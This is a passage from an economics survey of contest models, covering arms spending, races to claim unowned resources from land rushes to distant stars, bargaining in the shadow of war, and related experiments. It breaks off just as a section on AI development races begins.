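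A poorer side may also give in without fighting. In an extension of the model in *Accumulation of individual fitness or wealth as a population game* (2017), wealth itself determines strength, each side chooses only whether to fight or yield, and the loser of a fight loses more than the prize is worth. If the winner gains 100 and the loser loses 150, fighting a rival that won't yield is worthwhile only for a side with a better than 60 percent chance of winning. When the gap in wealth is wide, the poorer side yields and the richer one takes the whole prize, which makes it stronger in the next encounter. The paradox of power fails here because the poorer side can't make up for having less wealth by putting a larger share of it into fighting.

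### Military budgets

If the paradox describes states, poorer rivals should at least spend a larger share of their income on their armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes widely used estimates of military spending, gives a mixed picture for 2024:

| Rivals | Military spending, billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | 149 and 65 | 7.1% and 34% |
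| India and Pakistan | 86 and 10 | 2.3% and 2.7% |
| United States and China | 997 and 314 | 3.4% and 1.7% |

Ukraine fits the prediction best, with a share almost five times Russia's. But Ukraine was fighting an invasion on its own territory, so its higher stakes could explain the difference without Hirshleifer's model. Pakistan's share is only slightly larger than India's, although India's economy is about ten times the size. China's economy is smaller than that of the United States at market exchange rates, but its share is half as large, the opposite of the prediction.

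Spending levels are also far below those in the basic model, where equal rivals put half their resources into fighting at m = 1. The obvious reason is that most of a country's output cannot be captured. If only a fraction can be, the model predicts that the two sides together spend half of that fraction. India and Pakistan together spend about 2.3 percent of their combined GDP, which would fit the model if about 5 percent of their output were at stake. But the model also predicts equal spending, about 48 billion dollars each, and India spends more than eight times as much as Pakistan.

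The Cold War fits better. In the 1980s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 15–17 percent of its national product on defence, compared with about 6 percent in the United States. It also estimated that the Soviet economy was a little over half the size of the American one, which implies that the poorer side matched or exceeded the richer side's spending. Those estimates were uncertain. In 1976 the CIA had roughly doubled its figure for the Soviet defence burden, from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, mainly because it had underestimated what Soviet weapons cost to make.

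Even accurate figures would not isolate the effect of wealth. India also arms against China, and the United States maintains forces in several regions, so neither budget measures effort against a single rival. Alliances also affect spending, since a country may spend less if it can rely on allies' weapons or troops and more if it has promised to defend others. Soviet leaders could also impose a defence burden that American voters might have rejected. Following the same two rivals over time, as one grew richer and the threats, alliances and governments stayed much the same, would be a better test than comparing different pairs in one year.

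## Racing to claim resources that nobody owns yet

States mostly arm over land, trade and influence that exist today. Resources that people cannot reach yet, such as metals on the Moon or the energy of other stars, differ in two ways. Nobody owns them yet, so rivals can compete by arriving early as well as by being strong. The resources may also be worth far more than everything the rivals now own.

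### Claiming too early

Under a rule of first possession, the first person to occupy an unowned resource owns it. Barzel (1968), in *Optimal timing of innovations*, analysed such races for inventions, and Haddock (1986), in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, applied the analysis to land. Haddock imagines a farmer whose tools and labour earn 200 a year in the settled East. What they could earn in the West rises by 10 each year, and the best time to move is when it reaches 200. With a discount rate of 10 percent, competition instead brings a settler west ten years earlier, when they earn only 100 there, and the losses over those ten years exactly cancel all the later gains.

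The model in Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, gives the dates for a claim with a one-time cost. Suppose that a resource yields an income of 1 in the first year, that this income grows by 3 percent a year, and that people discount future money at 5 percent. The resource is then worth 1/(0.05 - 0.03), or 50, today. If a claim costs 100, claiming in year t has a net present value of

50·exp(-0.02t) - 100·exp(-0.05t)

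Someone without rivals would wait until the yearly income reaches 5, enough to cover the interest on the cost of the claim. That happens in year 54, when the resource is worth about 250. The gain of 150 is worth about 10 when discounted to today.

| Year of claim | Yearly income | Value of the resource | Gain at that date | Gain in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | -50 | -50 |
| 23 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
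| 40 | 3.3 | 166 | 66 | 9 |
| 54 | 5 | 250 | 150 | 10 |
| 70 | 8.2 | 408 | 308 | 9 |

With free racing, nobody can wait until year 54. A rival would claim in year 53 for almost the same gain, another would claim in year 52 to beat that rival, and so on back to year 23, when the resource is worth exactly what it costs to claim. The winner then gains nothing, so the race destroys the whole 10.

In this race only the winner pays, and the loss comes from tying up 100 for 31 years in something that earns less than the money could have earned elsewhere. Two equal rivals are enough to destroy the entire gain, as in the all-pay auction, because the slightest lead decides who gets the resource. In Tullock's contest, the loss comes instead from the losers' wasted efforts.

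### Unequal claimants, auctions and titles that expire

The race destroys less value if one party can claim more cheaply than the rest. Suppose that a claim costs one party 80 and everyone else 100. The cheaper party has to claim just before year 23, and its gain is worth about 6 today. Without rivals, it would have waited until year 46 and gained about 12. Lueck and Miceli caution that parties may also spend money on becoming the cheapest claimant, which uses up the advantage. They cite models in which the race never starts, because everyone knows who would win and the others stay out. In this example the others would not stay out, because they could claim at a profit if the cheaper party waited past year 23.

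A secure title solves the timing problem. If a government auctioned the resource today, bidders would offer up to about 10, and the winner would wait until year 54 because nobody else could take the resource first. The treasury would receive the gain that the race destroys. Haddock notes that the United States sells mineral rights on its continental shelf in roughly this way. If the government gave the title away early, the owner would also wait until the best date, but people would compete for the gift. Two equal lobbyists with m = 1 would together spend 5 competing for a title worth 10.

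Haddock also considers a tax that rises with the value of the land, which removes the reason to come early but requires officials to know that value. Another remedy is a title that expires, like a patent. In the example, a title lasting about 25 years would be worth two fifths as much as a permanent one, which would delay the race until year 54. The public would receive everything the resource yields once the title expired, unless the expiry set off a new race.

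Auctions require someone to describe the resource before anyone has reached it. This can be done for Haddock's examples, the Moon's surface and the deep-sea floor. Nobody can describe an invention that hasn't been thought of yet, so Haddock accepts first possession for inventions, limited by the term of a patent. A more serious difficulty for future resources is that all these remedies need an authority that can keep others out. Where several governments could seize the right to sell titles, Haddock expects them to compete for it and the strongest to win.

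### Homesteads, land rushes and water

The Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers public land in the United States almost free if they lived on it and farmed it. Anderson and Hill (1990), in *The Race for Property Rights*, argued that this policy caused a wasteful race. They reasoned that settlers who could have bought the land later, when it was worth farming, instead went early and endured years of poor returns to secure it.

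The Oklahoma land rushes offer a more direct test, because thousands of people raced for plots that the government had opened. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* uses the time and place of more than 73,000 homestead claims from five rushes and one lottery. Settlers raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, as Barzel's reasoning predicts, since a more valuable plot justifies more effort to reach it first. However, speed measures waste only indirectly, and a race lasting hours or days is a narrower test than a decision to settle decades too soon.

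*Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard 2026) defends homesteading by arguing that the rush itself was useful, because it brought millions of people into particular areas and so established American control there without military force. If this is right, selling the land later and in a more orderly way might have required more in extra military spending than the early farms lost in income. But much of that benefit to the United States was a loss to others who claimed the same territory. Even if settlement saved one country money, it can still count as effort in a larger contest over territory, with settlers taking the place of troops.

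Early claims can also produce information. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* studies water rights in the American West, where the first user of a stream had priority over later ones. At first nobody knew the best places to divert water, and each new claim gave later arrivals some information about them. The study concludes that even a rush need not have wasted the water's value. This defence applies best to resources that people must explore before they can use them, and is weaker for a deposit that several parties have already mapped.

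### A prize larger than everything the rivals own

A future resource may be so large that the fixed-prize formula gives a level of effort beyond the rivals' means. In *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, neither side can spend more than its endowment, R, and both spend all of it if the prize is large enough.

At m = 1, the poorer side does so once the prize exceeds four times its endowment. The richer side's best response is then to spend √(V·R2) - R2. As V grows, this amount rises until it reaches R1, everything the richer side has. Setting the two equal gives the size of prize from which both sides spend all they own:

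V = (R1 + R2)² / R2

For endowments of 3 and 1, this is 16, only four times their combined wealth.

| Prize | Richer side spends | Poorer side spends | Shares | Spending relative to the prize | Spending relative to wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 67% and 33% | 33% | 75% |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | 75% and 25% | 25% | 100% |
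| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 75% and 25% | 0.4% | 100% |

The paradox of power disappears as the prize grows. When the prize is 1,000, the last unit the richer side spends brings in about 62, so it has no reason to hold anything back. The poorer side would gain about 187 from one more unit, but it has none left. Both sides therefore spend everything, and at m = 1 their shares match their endowments. A less decisive contest would make the shares less unequal, with the richer side getting 63 percent at m = 0.5.

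Credit could restore the paradox of power. If both sides could borrow freely against the prize of 1,000, each would spend 250 and get half. Together they would spend half the prize instead of 0.4 percent of it. Loans that large seem unlikely, because lenders would have to trust the winner to repay them when no court could reach the resource. Smaller loans would still raise the poorer side's share if both sides could borrow the same amount. If each borrowed 4, they would have 7 and 5 to spend, and the poorer side's share would rise from 25 to 42 percent.

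### Two measures of waste

In the last row of the table, rent dissipation is only 0.4 percent, but the two sides have spent all the wealth they started with. Someone who cares mainly about what people will eventually do with the resource can nearly ignore this loss, while people who die before anyone can use the resource lose everything they have.

Neither figure includes harm to the prize itself, and that harm matters more as the prize grows. A 1 percent chance that the rivalry destroys a prize of 1,000 is an expected loss of 10, two and a half times what the two sides spend in total. Racing to claim a resource too early can also destroy value without raising anyone's military spending. The model assumes that the prize arrives whatever the rivals do. If they need their present wealth to build the ships or machines that make the resource usable, spending it all on strength could mean that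 nobody ever gets to use the resource.

### Discounting, and values that level off

Both sides spend everything only if the prize is worth enough to them now. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a prize of 1,000 that is a hundred years away is worth about 6.7 today. The poorer side still spends its whole endowment of 1, but the richer side spends only about 1.6 of its 3 and gets 62 percent. Both would spend everything only if the prize were less than about 83 years away, or about 413 years at a discount rate of 1 percent. The most distant resources should therefore attract heavy spending today only from unusually patient parties.

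The model also assumes that a thousand units are worth a thousand times as much as one. Many people would probably value the first few units far more than the last few. That preference alone does not change the result if each side gets a guaranteed share and would otherwise have kept its present wealth until the prize arrived. Each unit spent on the contest still returns many more, and even someone who cares little about extra wealth is better off with a larger total.

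It does matter when rivals must give up consumption today. Suppose that each doubling of what a side consumes is worth the same to it, and that it cares equally about the present and the future. Side 1 then chooses its effort, x1, to maximise

ln(R1 - x1) + ln(p1·V)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because ln(p1·V) equals ln(p1) + ln(V), the size of the prize has no effect on the best effort. With endowments of 3 and 1 and a proportional rule, the richer side spends about 0.76 and the poorer side about 0.40, whether the prize is 1,000 or a million. These are 25 and 40 percent of their endowments, and the shares are 66 and 34 percent. The weaker side again tries relatively harder and gains ground, because the richer side now has a reason to hold something back.

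A side might also want only a limited amount. If it needs just 10 of the 1,000 units and its rival spends 3, spending about 0.03 is enough under the proportional rule. If both sides want only 10 units, spending falls almost to zero. In a winner-take-all contest, a side can't secure a small portion with certainty, however little it wants. Heavy spending on a vast prize therefore requires either patient rivals who keep wanting more or a contest that leaves the loser with nothing.

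### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998) argues in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that races without property rights could use up much of the universe even if few people wanted that at the start. In the model, colonists travel between stars and other "oases" by sending out seeds. A seed that lands safely grows into a colony, which uses local resources to send out more seeds. The first seed to reach an oasis gets it, and nobody can enforce a claim before landing.

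Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary and that distant colonies make their own decisions. Some colonists will stop to enjoy what they have found, and others will use all their resources to move on. After enough generations, the descendants of those who travel fastest make up the entire front of the wave of colonization, even if nobody drives the slower colonists out.

At a stable front, an average of only one seed launched from each oasis survives to settle another. If more survived, colonists could trade some for speed and pull ahead. This resembles complete rent dissipation, since everything a colony can quickly put to use goes into producing a single successor. Colonists would also accept far fewer seeds if each were sturdier. If the risk of destruction is the same for every unit of distance, a million seeds that are twice as hardy are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

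According to Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons", colonists who fall behind would hurry to catch up and would take whatever supports rapid growth, leaving resources that are slow to exploit largely untouched. The conclusion is therefore narrower than the title suggests, because the race would use up only the resources that are useful for speed, and these may not be everything of value.

One reply is that a patient group can imitate the fastest colonists, racing as hard as they do until no unclaimed oases remain within reach, and only then using its resources for other purposes. This would preserve much of what lies behind the front, but the group would have to keep its goals unchanged over very long periods and distances. Hanson does not fully consider this strategy because he assumes that colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that served their ancestors at the front. Hanson (2008)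 later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

Selection also needs many generations. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation able to use the resources of its own star system could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. Such long jumps would leave few generations in which the fastest could displace the rest. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, so a tiny advantage in speed has limited time to grow into a large one.

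### Two groups racing for the stars

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) considers two groups that set out from the same place. If each knows the other's plans, the richer group takes everything. It matches the weight and destinations of the poorer group's probes and uses its remaining resources to make its own faster, and a slight lead decides who gets each destination. With endowments of 3 and 1, the shares would be 100 and 0 percent, compared with 75 and 25 under the proportional rule.

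The weaker group has a chance if it can launch in secret, or if both groups' probes have the same maximum speed, which collisions with dust may impose. In the second case, the richer group can only buy more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets.

Distance weakens the pressure to start early. A probe wins by arriving first, and a faster one can overtake a rival that left before it. Over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, an increase in speed of one part in a billion makes up for waiting a year. Sandberg also describes a race to a destination 200 light years away in which one group controls 80 percent of the solar system's resources and arrives in 240 years. The other group would need 361 years if it left directly, but it can arrive in 214 by first collecting resources from nearby stars and then launching faster probes. The first group could have done the same,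 so the example shows a mistake by the stronger group more than an advantage of being weaker. Competition may still lead groups to claim nearby resources earlier, because those resources provide the means to go further.

The energy needed for speed is small compared with the resources within reach, so Sandberg does not find that settlement on this scale would waste a significant part of them. But Sandberg warns that early conflict could cause very large losses, as could any incentive to use resources long before the best time. By one estimate, using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

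### The Sun and the Moon

A race for the Sun's energy could begin much sooner. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Collectors would power the mining of material for more collectors, so an early lead would grow. By the post's estimate, the first builder's collecting area would increase about 80-fold in four years. A rival starting then would have to invest $40 billion to match an initial $500 million.

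These figures depend on assumptions about machines that do not yet exist, and the post's author calls the construction time a subjective estimate. Commenters also doubted that space would decide who gains control, because rapid economic growth on Earth might give one side control first. If the 80-fold figure is roughly right, however, the race would be far more decisive than a proportional contest, because the follower would have to match the leader's four years of growth as well as its first investment.

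According to the German Marshall Fund's *Powering the Next Space Age*, NASA announced in August 2025 that it aimed to build a nuclear reactor on the Moon by 2030, while China and Russia plan one for the mid-2030s. The Interpreter's *The real battle for the Moon's resources is here on Earth* argues that contracts signed before lunar mining starts could determine how it is governed. Both sources suggest competition for an early position, but they do not show that anyone is moving too soon in Barzel's sense, since a base can also serve science and national prestige.

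Space law leaves some room for a race. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that the Outer Space Treaty forbids states to appropriate outer space, but that lawyers disagree about whether someone may own material after removing it. American law allows companies to own what they mine from asteroids. If that reading prevails, miners will own what they extract from a deposit but not the deposit itself. Lueck and Miceli call this the rule of capture and show that it leads to overuse rather than a single early claim. When several landowners sit above one oil field, for example, each has reason to pump the oil before the others do.

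### Whether arriving first secures ownership

All the models of these races assume that whoever arrives first can keep what they find. Haddock doubts that this was true for most of history. The Normans knew that the Saxons had settled England before them and took it anyway, and American law did not recognise the Indians as owners of land they had occupied first. A rule of first possession works only if someone is willing and able to enforce it, so Haddock regards it as a civilised form of "mightiest possession".

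Insecure ownership makes early claims less attractive. Suppose that in the example with a claim cost of 100, the owner has a 2 percent chance each year of losing the resource to a stronger newcomer. This halves the value of a claim, so under free racing the resource is claimed in year 46 instead of year 23. The delay saves some of the value that the earlier race would have destroyed, but the risk of losing the resource also gives owners and newcomers a reason to spend on defence and attack.

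Distant resources may be easier to hold than land on Earth. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a claimed star system, because its owners could destroy the resources before an invader got them. The threat does not deter an invader who wants something other than the resources, and owners may not carry it out if they would rather surrender a part than lose everything. Hanson leaves differences in the cost of defence out of the model. A claim closer to the Sun can lose its value even if nobody damages it. The forum post notes that a latecomer could build collectors nearer the Sun and shade the first builder's. Arriving early would then give only a temporary lead, and each side would need enough strength to stop the other from building in front of it.

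## Why bargaining over shares does not stop the arming

War usually destroys part of the resource both sides want, so some division of it will normally leave each side better off than fighting. In contest models, sides that expect to agree on a division still arm, because the share each can demand depends on how well it would do if the talks failed.

### What a side could get without a deal

A side's threat point is what it would get if bargaining failed. The surplus from settling is the total value of a deal to both sides minus the sum of their threat points.

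Suppose two sides compete for a prize of 100, with m = 1, and a war would destroy 40 percent of it. They first choose their strength, then observe each other's and negotiate. If the talks fail, they fight over the remaining 60. With equal strength, each can expect 30 from a war, so the surplus from settling is 40. The cost of arming doesn't enter the bargaining, because both sides have already paid it.

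If the two sides split the surplus equally, a side with a winning chance of p receives 60p + 20. It gets the 20 however weak it is, so arming affects only how the other 60 is divided. By the usual formula, each side spends a quarter of that 60, or 15, on arming. Each then receives 50 and keeps 35, whereas it would keep only 15 if they armed as much and fought. A side that disarmed alone would receive only 20, less than the 35 it keeps by arming.

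If shares follow winning chances instead, the whole 100 depends on strength, and each side spends 25.

| How the sides settle | Each spends on strength | Each keeps | Each would keep if they fought after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares follow winning chances | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Equal split, binding before anyone arms | 0 | 50 | – |

Sides certain to fight also spend 15 each, because they compete only for the 60 that will survive. Sides that expect peace can therefore arm more than sides that expect war, as they do here when shares follow winning chances.

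In the model with production, war destroys part of what the sides make. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that sides that divide output according to their chances of winning arm exactly as much as sides that expect to fight. This is because destruction reduces by the same proportion both the gain from an extra weapon and the value of the output given up for it. With endowments of 100 each, m = 1 and 40 percent destruction, each side puts 50 into arms in both cases. Each side ends with 50 if they settle and 30 if they fight. Splitting the surplus from settlement equally lowers arming to 37.5 and leaves each side with 62.5.

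Under that rule, the threat of a more destructive war leads both sides to arm less, so they keep more if they settle. If war would destroy 90 percent of the fixed prize of 100, each side would spend only 2.5 on strength and keep 47.5. But if the talks then broke down, the two sides would lose 90 instead of 40.

A surplus can also exist when war destroys nothing. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the example of a victor that takes all the contested land but not the people on it, who flee to the loser's territory. The victor then has too few workers for its land, while the loser has too many.

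### How the rule of division changes the arming

In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) asked which rules of division lead to the least arming. In their model two sides contest a piece of land, and each divides its labour between weapons and production. Each extra unit of land adds less to output than the one before, so both sides prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on all of it.

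Three rules from bargaining theory divide the gains from a settlement differently. "Split the surplus" gives both sides the same gain over their threat points. "Equal sacrifice" leaves both sides the same amount short of their best possible outcome, which is what each would get if its rival accepted only the rival's own threat point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

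When every unit of the prize is worth the same, as in the example with a prize of 100, the three rules give the same division. They differ if, for example, each side values land by the square root of the amount it holds. Suppose that the sides contest 100 units, that a war would destroy nothing, and that their chances of winning are 60 and 40 percent. The stronger side then values a war as much as a certain 36 units, and the weaker side as much as a certain 16. Neither would settle for less, so the stronger side could get at most 84 units in a settlement and the weaker side at most 64.

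| Rule | Division at winning chances of 60 and 40 percent | Land gained from one more percentage point of winning chance, starting from equality |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64 and 36 | 1.4 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61 and 39 | 1.1 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58 and 42 | 0.8 |

Equally strong sides get 50 units each under all three rules. But the rules differ in how much a side gains by becoming stronger, so they also differ in how much both sides spend on arms. Anbarci and colleagues prove that, between identical sides, the split-the-surplus rule leads to the most arming and the equal-sacrifice rule to the least. Since each side gets half the land under every rule, both are better off under equal sacrifice.

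An equal split of the surplus reduced arming in the first example, but here it makes the shares of land depend more on strength than the chances of winning do. In the first example, the surplus came from avoiding destruction, and each side got half of it regardless of strength. Here the surplus arises because each extra unit of land is worth less than the last. The stronger side expects to hold more land, so it needs more additional land than its rival to gain the same value.

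Anbarci and colleagues use the result to explain why governments that arm also condemn threats. They cite Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces the threat or use of force, although Japan has "self-defense" forces. Such statements can look hypocritical, but they give everyone less reason to arm if they discourage negotiators from basing shares on who would win a war.

This shows that a norm against threats would be useful, but it is not evidence that such statements change how states bargain. The model also takes the rule as given. In the example, a side that has reached a 60 percent chance of winning would get six more units under split the surplus than under equal sacrifice, and nothing in the model stops it from insisting on split the surplus.

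In simulations, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice remained the best rule for both sides unless they differed substantially, in which case there might be no rule that both preferred. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* adds trade between the rivals. If the gains from trade are large enough, either the split-the-surplus rule or the equal-sacrifice rule can support peace with no arms at all. But the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, always leads to some arming. In the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor looks for better rules by changing the fallback outcome from which bargaining starts, and treats the problem as open.

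### When fully informed sides still fight

Many explanations of war rely on mistakes or secrets. Each side knows its own strength better than its rival does and has reason to exaggerate it, so the two may disagree about what a fair settlement would be. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that two sides may fight even when they know everything about each other, if winning today brings a lasting advantage.

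A version in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's later survey has two rounds. Suppose the sides contest a prize of 100 in each round, with m = 1, and care equally about both rounds. A war in the first round eliminates the loser for good and destroys a tenth of each prize. If the sides settle instead, splitting the surplus equally, they have to arm again for the second round, spending 22.5 each. Leaving aside what they have already spent on first-round arms, each side gets 50 now and 27.5 later from settling, or 77.5 in total. War gives each side an even chance of winning 180, worth 90 on average. War is worth more because it saves the two sides 45 together in future arming and destroys only 20.

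If the war destroyed 40 percent of both prizes, fighting would be worth only 60 to each side, while settling would be worth 85. Fighting is worth more than settling only if war destroys less than 20 percent of the prizes. That threshold falls to 14 percent if the sides care half as much about the second round as about the first, and rises to a third if the alternative is an armed peace lasting very many rounds. Caring about the future therefore makes war more attractive in this model, whereas in many other models of repeated dealings it helps people cooperate.

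The result depends on how final a victory is. If the loser can recover and rearm, the winner has to keep arming too and saves less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas reply that the loser need not disappear, as long as it stays much weaker. The result also depends on attitudes to risk. A side that values its winnings by their square root would consider an even chance of winning 180 worth the same as 45 for certain, and would prefer to settle.

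Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, found another reason to fight that applies even without a second round. In their model, each side builds up capacity in advance, such as an army or a legal team, and spends more only if it fights. Settling avoids that extra spending, so both sides would rather bargain once the build-up is over. But before the build-up, a much stronger side may prefer to rule out bargaining.

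In one case of the model, a side's effort is its spending on fighting multiplied by the square root of its build-up. Suppose the prize is 100, both sides face the same costs, and each unit of the stronger side's effort counts three times as much as its rival's.

| | Both expect war | Both expect a settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's build-up | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| Weaker side's build-up | 0.9 | 9.4 |
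| Spending on fighting, each | 9 | 0 |
| Stronger side's winning chance or share | 90% | 75% |
| Stronger side keeps | 72.9 | 65.6 |
| Weaker side keeps | 0.1 | 15.6 |

A weaker side that expects war builds almost no capacity, because it will probably lose. If it expects a settlement, it builds as much as its rival, because capacity then brings a larger share without a fight. The stronger side therefore gains by committing itself to war, although the two sides together lose about 8. In this example, it gains once its effort counts about 2.3 times as much as its rival's. Schaller and Skaperdas conclude that balanced strength favours peace. They also note that all of the United States' foreign wars since 1983 were against much weaker opponents, though a country might choose weak opponents because it expects to beat them easily.

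The order of decisions also matters in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018), where two sides can fight over what they produce and the victor loses part of what it seizes from the loser. Both sides prefer peace if they arm before choosing between war and peace, but the richer side may prefer war if they choose before arming. The richer side would lose little in a war it won because most of the output is already its own, and the poorer side has less reason to arm because its main prize would be damaged.

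If the endowments are 150 and 50, m = 1, and a fifth of any captured output is lost, the richer side can expect about 55 from a war and 50 from an armed settlement. The poorer side can expect about 41 from a war and 50 from an armed settlement.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that the poorer side may be able to secure peace by giving the richer side some of its resources, even though this makes the two sides more unequal. Suppose the poorer side hands over 10 of its 50 units in advance. It will then put its remaining 40 into weapons whether it expects war or peace, so the richer side gains nothing from choosing war. If war would cause even slight general destruction, the richer side will prefer to settle. The poorer side ends with about 49 units instead of 41.

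Rivals may also reject a deal because they care about their relative position. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) models a small population of states in which decision rules spread if they leave a state better off than the others. A state can then benefit from a costly war that harms its rival more. With very many states, a state facing an equally strong opponent accepts any share above 25 percent, which is what it could expect to keep after a war. With four states it demands at least a third. With only two it demands half, so any proposal other than an equal division leads to war.

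### Settlement under threat in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the prediction that caring about the future encourages war. Participants could settle for a certain payoff or enter a destructive conflict that might leave them with everything or nothing. The game continued after each round with a fixed probability, and a higher probability made the future more important. As predicted, participants fought more when this probability was higher.

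Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, extended this design to test how arming affects the choice between settling and fighting. They paired 108 people at George Mason University to compete for 100 experimental dollars per round, and each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another. Each participant bought up to five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and chose to settle or fight. A settlement divided the prize in proportion to arms, but both had to pay for arms again every round. If either chose to fight, a lottery weighted by arms picked a permanent winner, and neither paid for arms again.

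In one version, a fight destroyed 10 dollars of the prize for every unit of arms the pair had bought, and in the other it destroyed a fixed 10 dollars.

| Destruction | Price of a unit of arms | Average arms bought | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with arms | 10 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| Always 10 dollars | 10 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| Grows with arms | 30 | 1.99 | 55% |
| Always 10 dollars | 30 | 2.65 | 70% |

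Smith and colleagues conclude that people settle more readily when weapons make a war more destructive. However, their two versions also differ in how much a fight destroyed, which was around 60 dollars in the first and only 10 in the second when each person bought the average of about three units. The result may therefore show only that people avoid very destructive fights, whether or not arming causes the destruction. The percentages also understate how often pairs fought, because one person could start a fight alone. If partners' choices were unrelated, a 37.5 percent rate of choosing to fight would lead to conflict in about 61 percent of pairs.

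When destruction grew with arms, cheaper arms made participants more willing to settle. Keeping the peace then cost less in each round, and a fight with larger stocks of weapons destroyed more. But even in the most peaceful version, participants bought about three units each, although theory predicted two. Smith and colleagues also rounded negative totals up to zero, which may have encouraged risky choices, especially when arms were expensive.

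Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Lacomba and colleagues in which the loser of a fight could destroy some or all of the prize before the winner claimed it. Participants cooperated more when losers had this option. The option makes war less worthwhile without requiring either side to arm more in advance.

Evidence on whether unequal strength leads to more conflict is mixed. Schaller and Skaperdas review three experiments, none of which included a build-up like the one in their own model. In one, players took turns making offers, and if bargaining broke down, a lottery with fixed, unequal chances decided the outcome. Players fought more than theory predicted, but not more often when their chances were more unequal. In another, by Kimbrough and colleagues, players could avoid a contest by letting a random device decide the outcome. Greater inequality led to somewhat more conflict,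 though less than predicted. *Evolutionary determinants of war* adds that stronger players in this experiment often refused an equal split even when refusing cost them a lot of money.

The third experiment, by Herbst and colleagues, compared ready-made divisions with divisions the players had to negotiate through simultaneous demands. Unequal strength increased conflict only when the players negotiated, which Herbst and colleagues attribute to uncertainty about what the other player would demand. Players who know each other's strength can therefore still fail to agree, because neither knows which rule of division the other has in mind.

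### Agreeing before or after the build-up

Rivals who expect to divide a resource in the distant future can negotiate now or wait until they are able to reach it. If they wait, they can still avoid a war, but they will already have paid for their arms. In the example with a prize of 100, each side is left with 50 if they agree early and 35 if they agree late.

For a very large prize the difference looks much smaller. In the earlier case, two sides with endowments of 3 and 1 spend everything they own on arms to compete for a prize of 1,000. If a war would destroy 40 percent of the prize, they can expect 450 and 150 from fighting. A late settlement that splits the surplus equally gives them 650 and 350. It saves the 400 that war would destroy, and an early agreement would have saved only another 4, the amount spent on arms. An early agreement is therefore valuable here mainly because it could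 prevent a confrontation between two fully armed rivals, whose talks might fail.

An early agreement to stay unarmed is hard to enforce. If both sides agree to split the prize of 100 equally and stay unarmed, one that secretly buys a single unit of strength can demand a new division. It would be certain to win a war, so under an equal split of the surplus it would receive 80, or 79 after paying for the unit. If the situation repeated, fear of returning to the armed settlement could deter cheating. The cheater gains 29 once and loses 15 in every later round, so the agreement can hold if each side values the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one. But a contest for the long-term future may take place only once, leaving no later round in which to punish a cheater. The sides would then need inspections that catch a build-up early enough for the other side to respond, as proposals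 for verified slowdowns in AI development also assume.

An early agreement can also make present inequalities permanent. If the sides with endowments of 3 and 1 divided the future in proportion to what they own today, the richer side would receive three quarters of it because of a lead that might have disappeared within a generation. The problem is worse for people outside the bargaining. A poor country without an army has almost no threat point, and people who are not yet born have none, so any rule based on threats gives them nothing unless a negotiator chooses to speak for them.

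However, nobody knows today who will be ahead when the resource comes within reach, which makes equal terms easier to accept early on. Suppose the leading side will get 75 of the 100 units and the other 25, and both sides value what they get by its square root. A side that thinks it has an even chance of leading would accept any guaranteed share above about 47, so both would agree to an equal split even if arming cost nothing. Once one side is known to have a 90 percent chance of leading, it will demand at least about 69. Its rival will accept about 29, so they can still agree, but only on terms that favour the likely leader.

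The argument for early agreement is weaker if one side is already far ahead or both are too confident. If each side believed it had a 70 percent chance of leading, each would demand about 57 of the 100, so no division could satisfy both.

The sides could also settle only part of the matter early. Suppose they guarantee each side 30 of the 100 units, whichever one falls behind, and leave the other 40 to be divided later by strength. At m = 1 each would then spend 10 on strength instead of 25 and be left with 40 instead of 25. But the side that gets ahead must still honour the guarantee when it could take more, so the guarantee needs the same kind of enforcement as a full agreement.

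## What contest models say about speed and disaster in AI races

In an ordinary contest, a rival can always avoid a loss by spending nothing. That protection disappears when one rival's effort can cause a disaster that harms them all. Most economic models of AI races add such a disaster to a contest, so the rivals can destroy the prize as well as overspend to win it.

### A loss that staying out does not prevent

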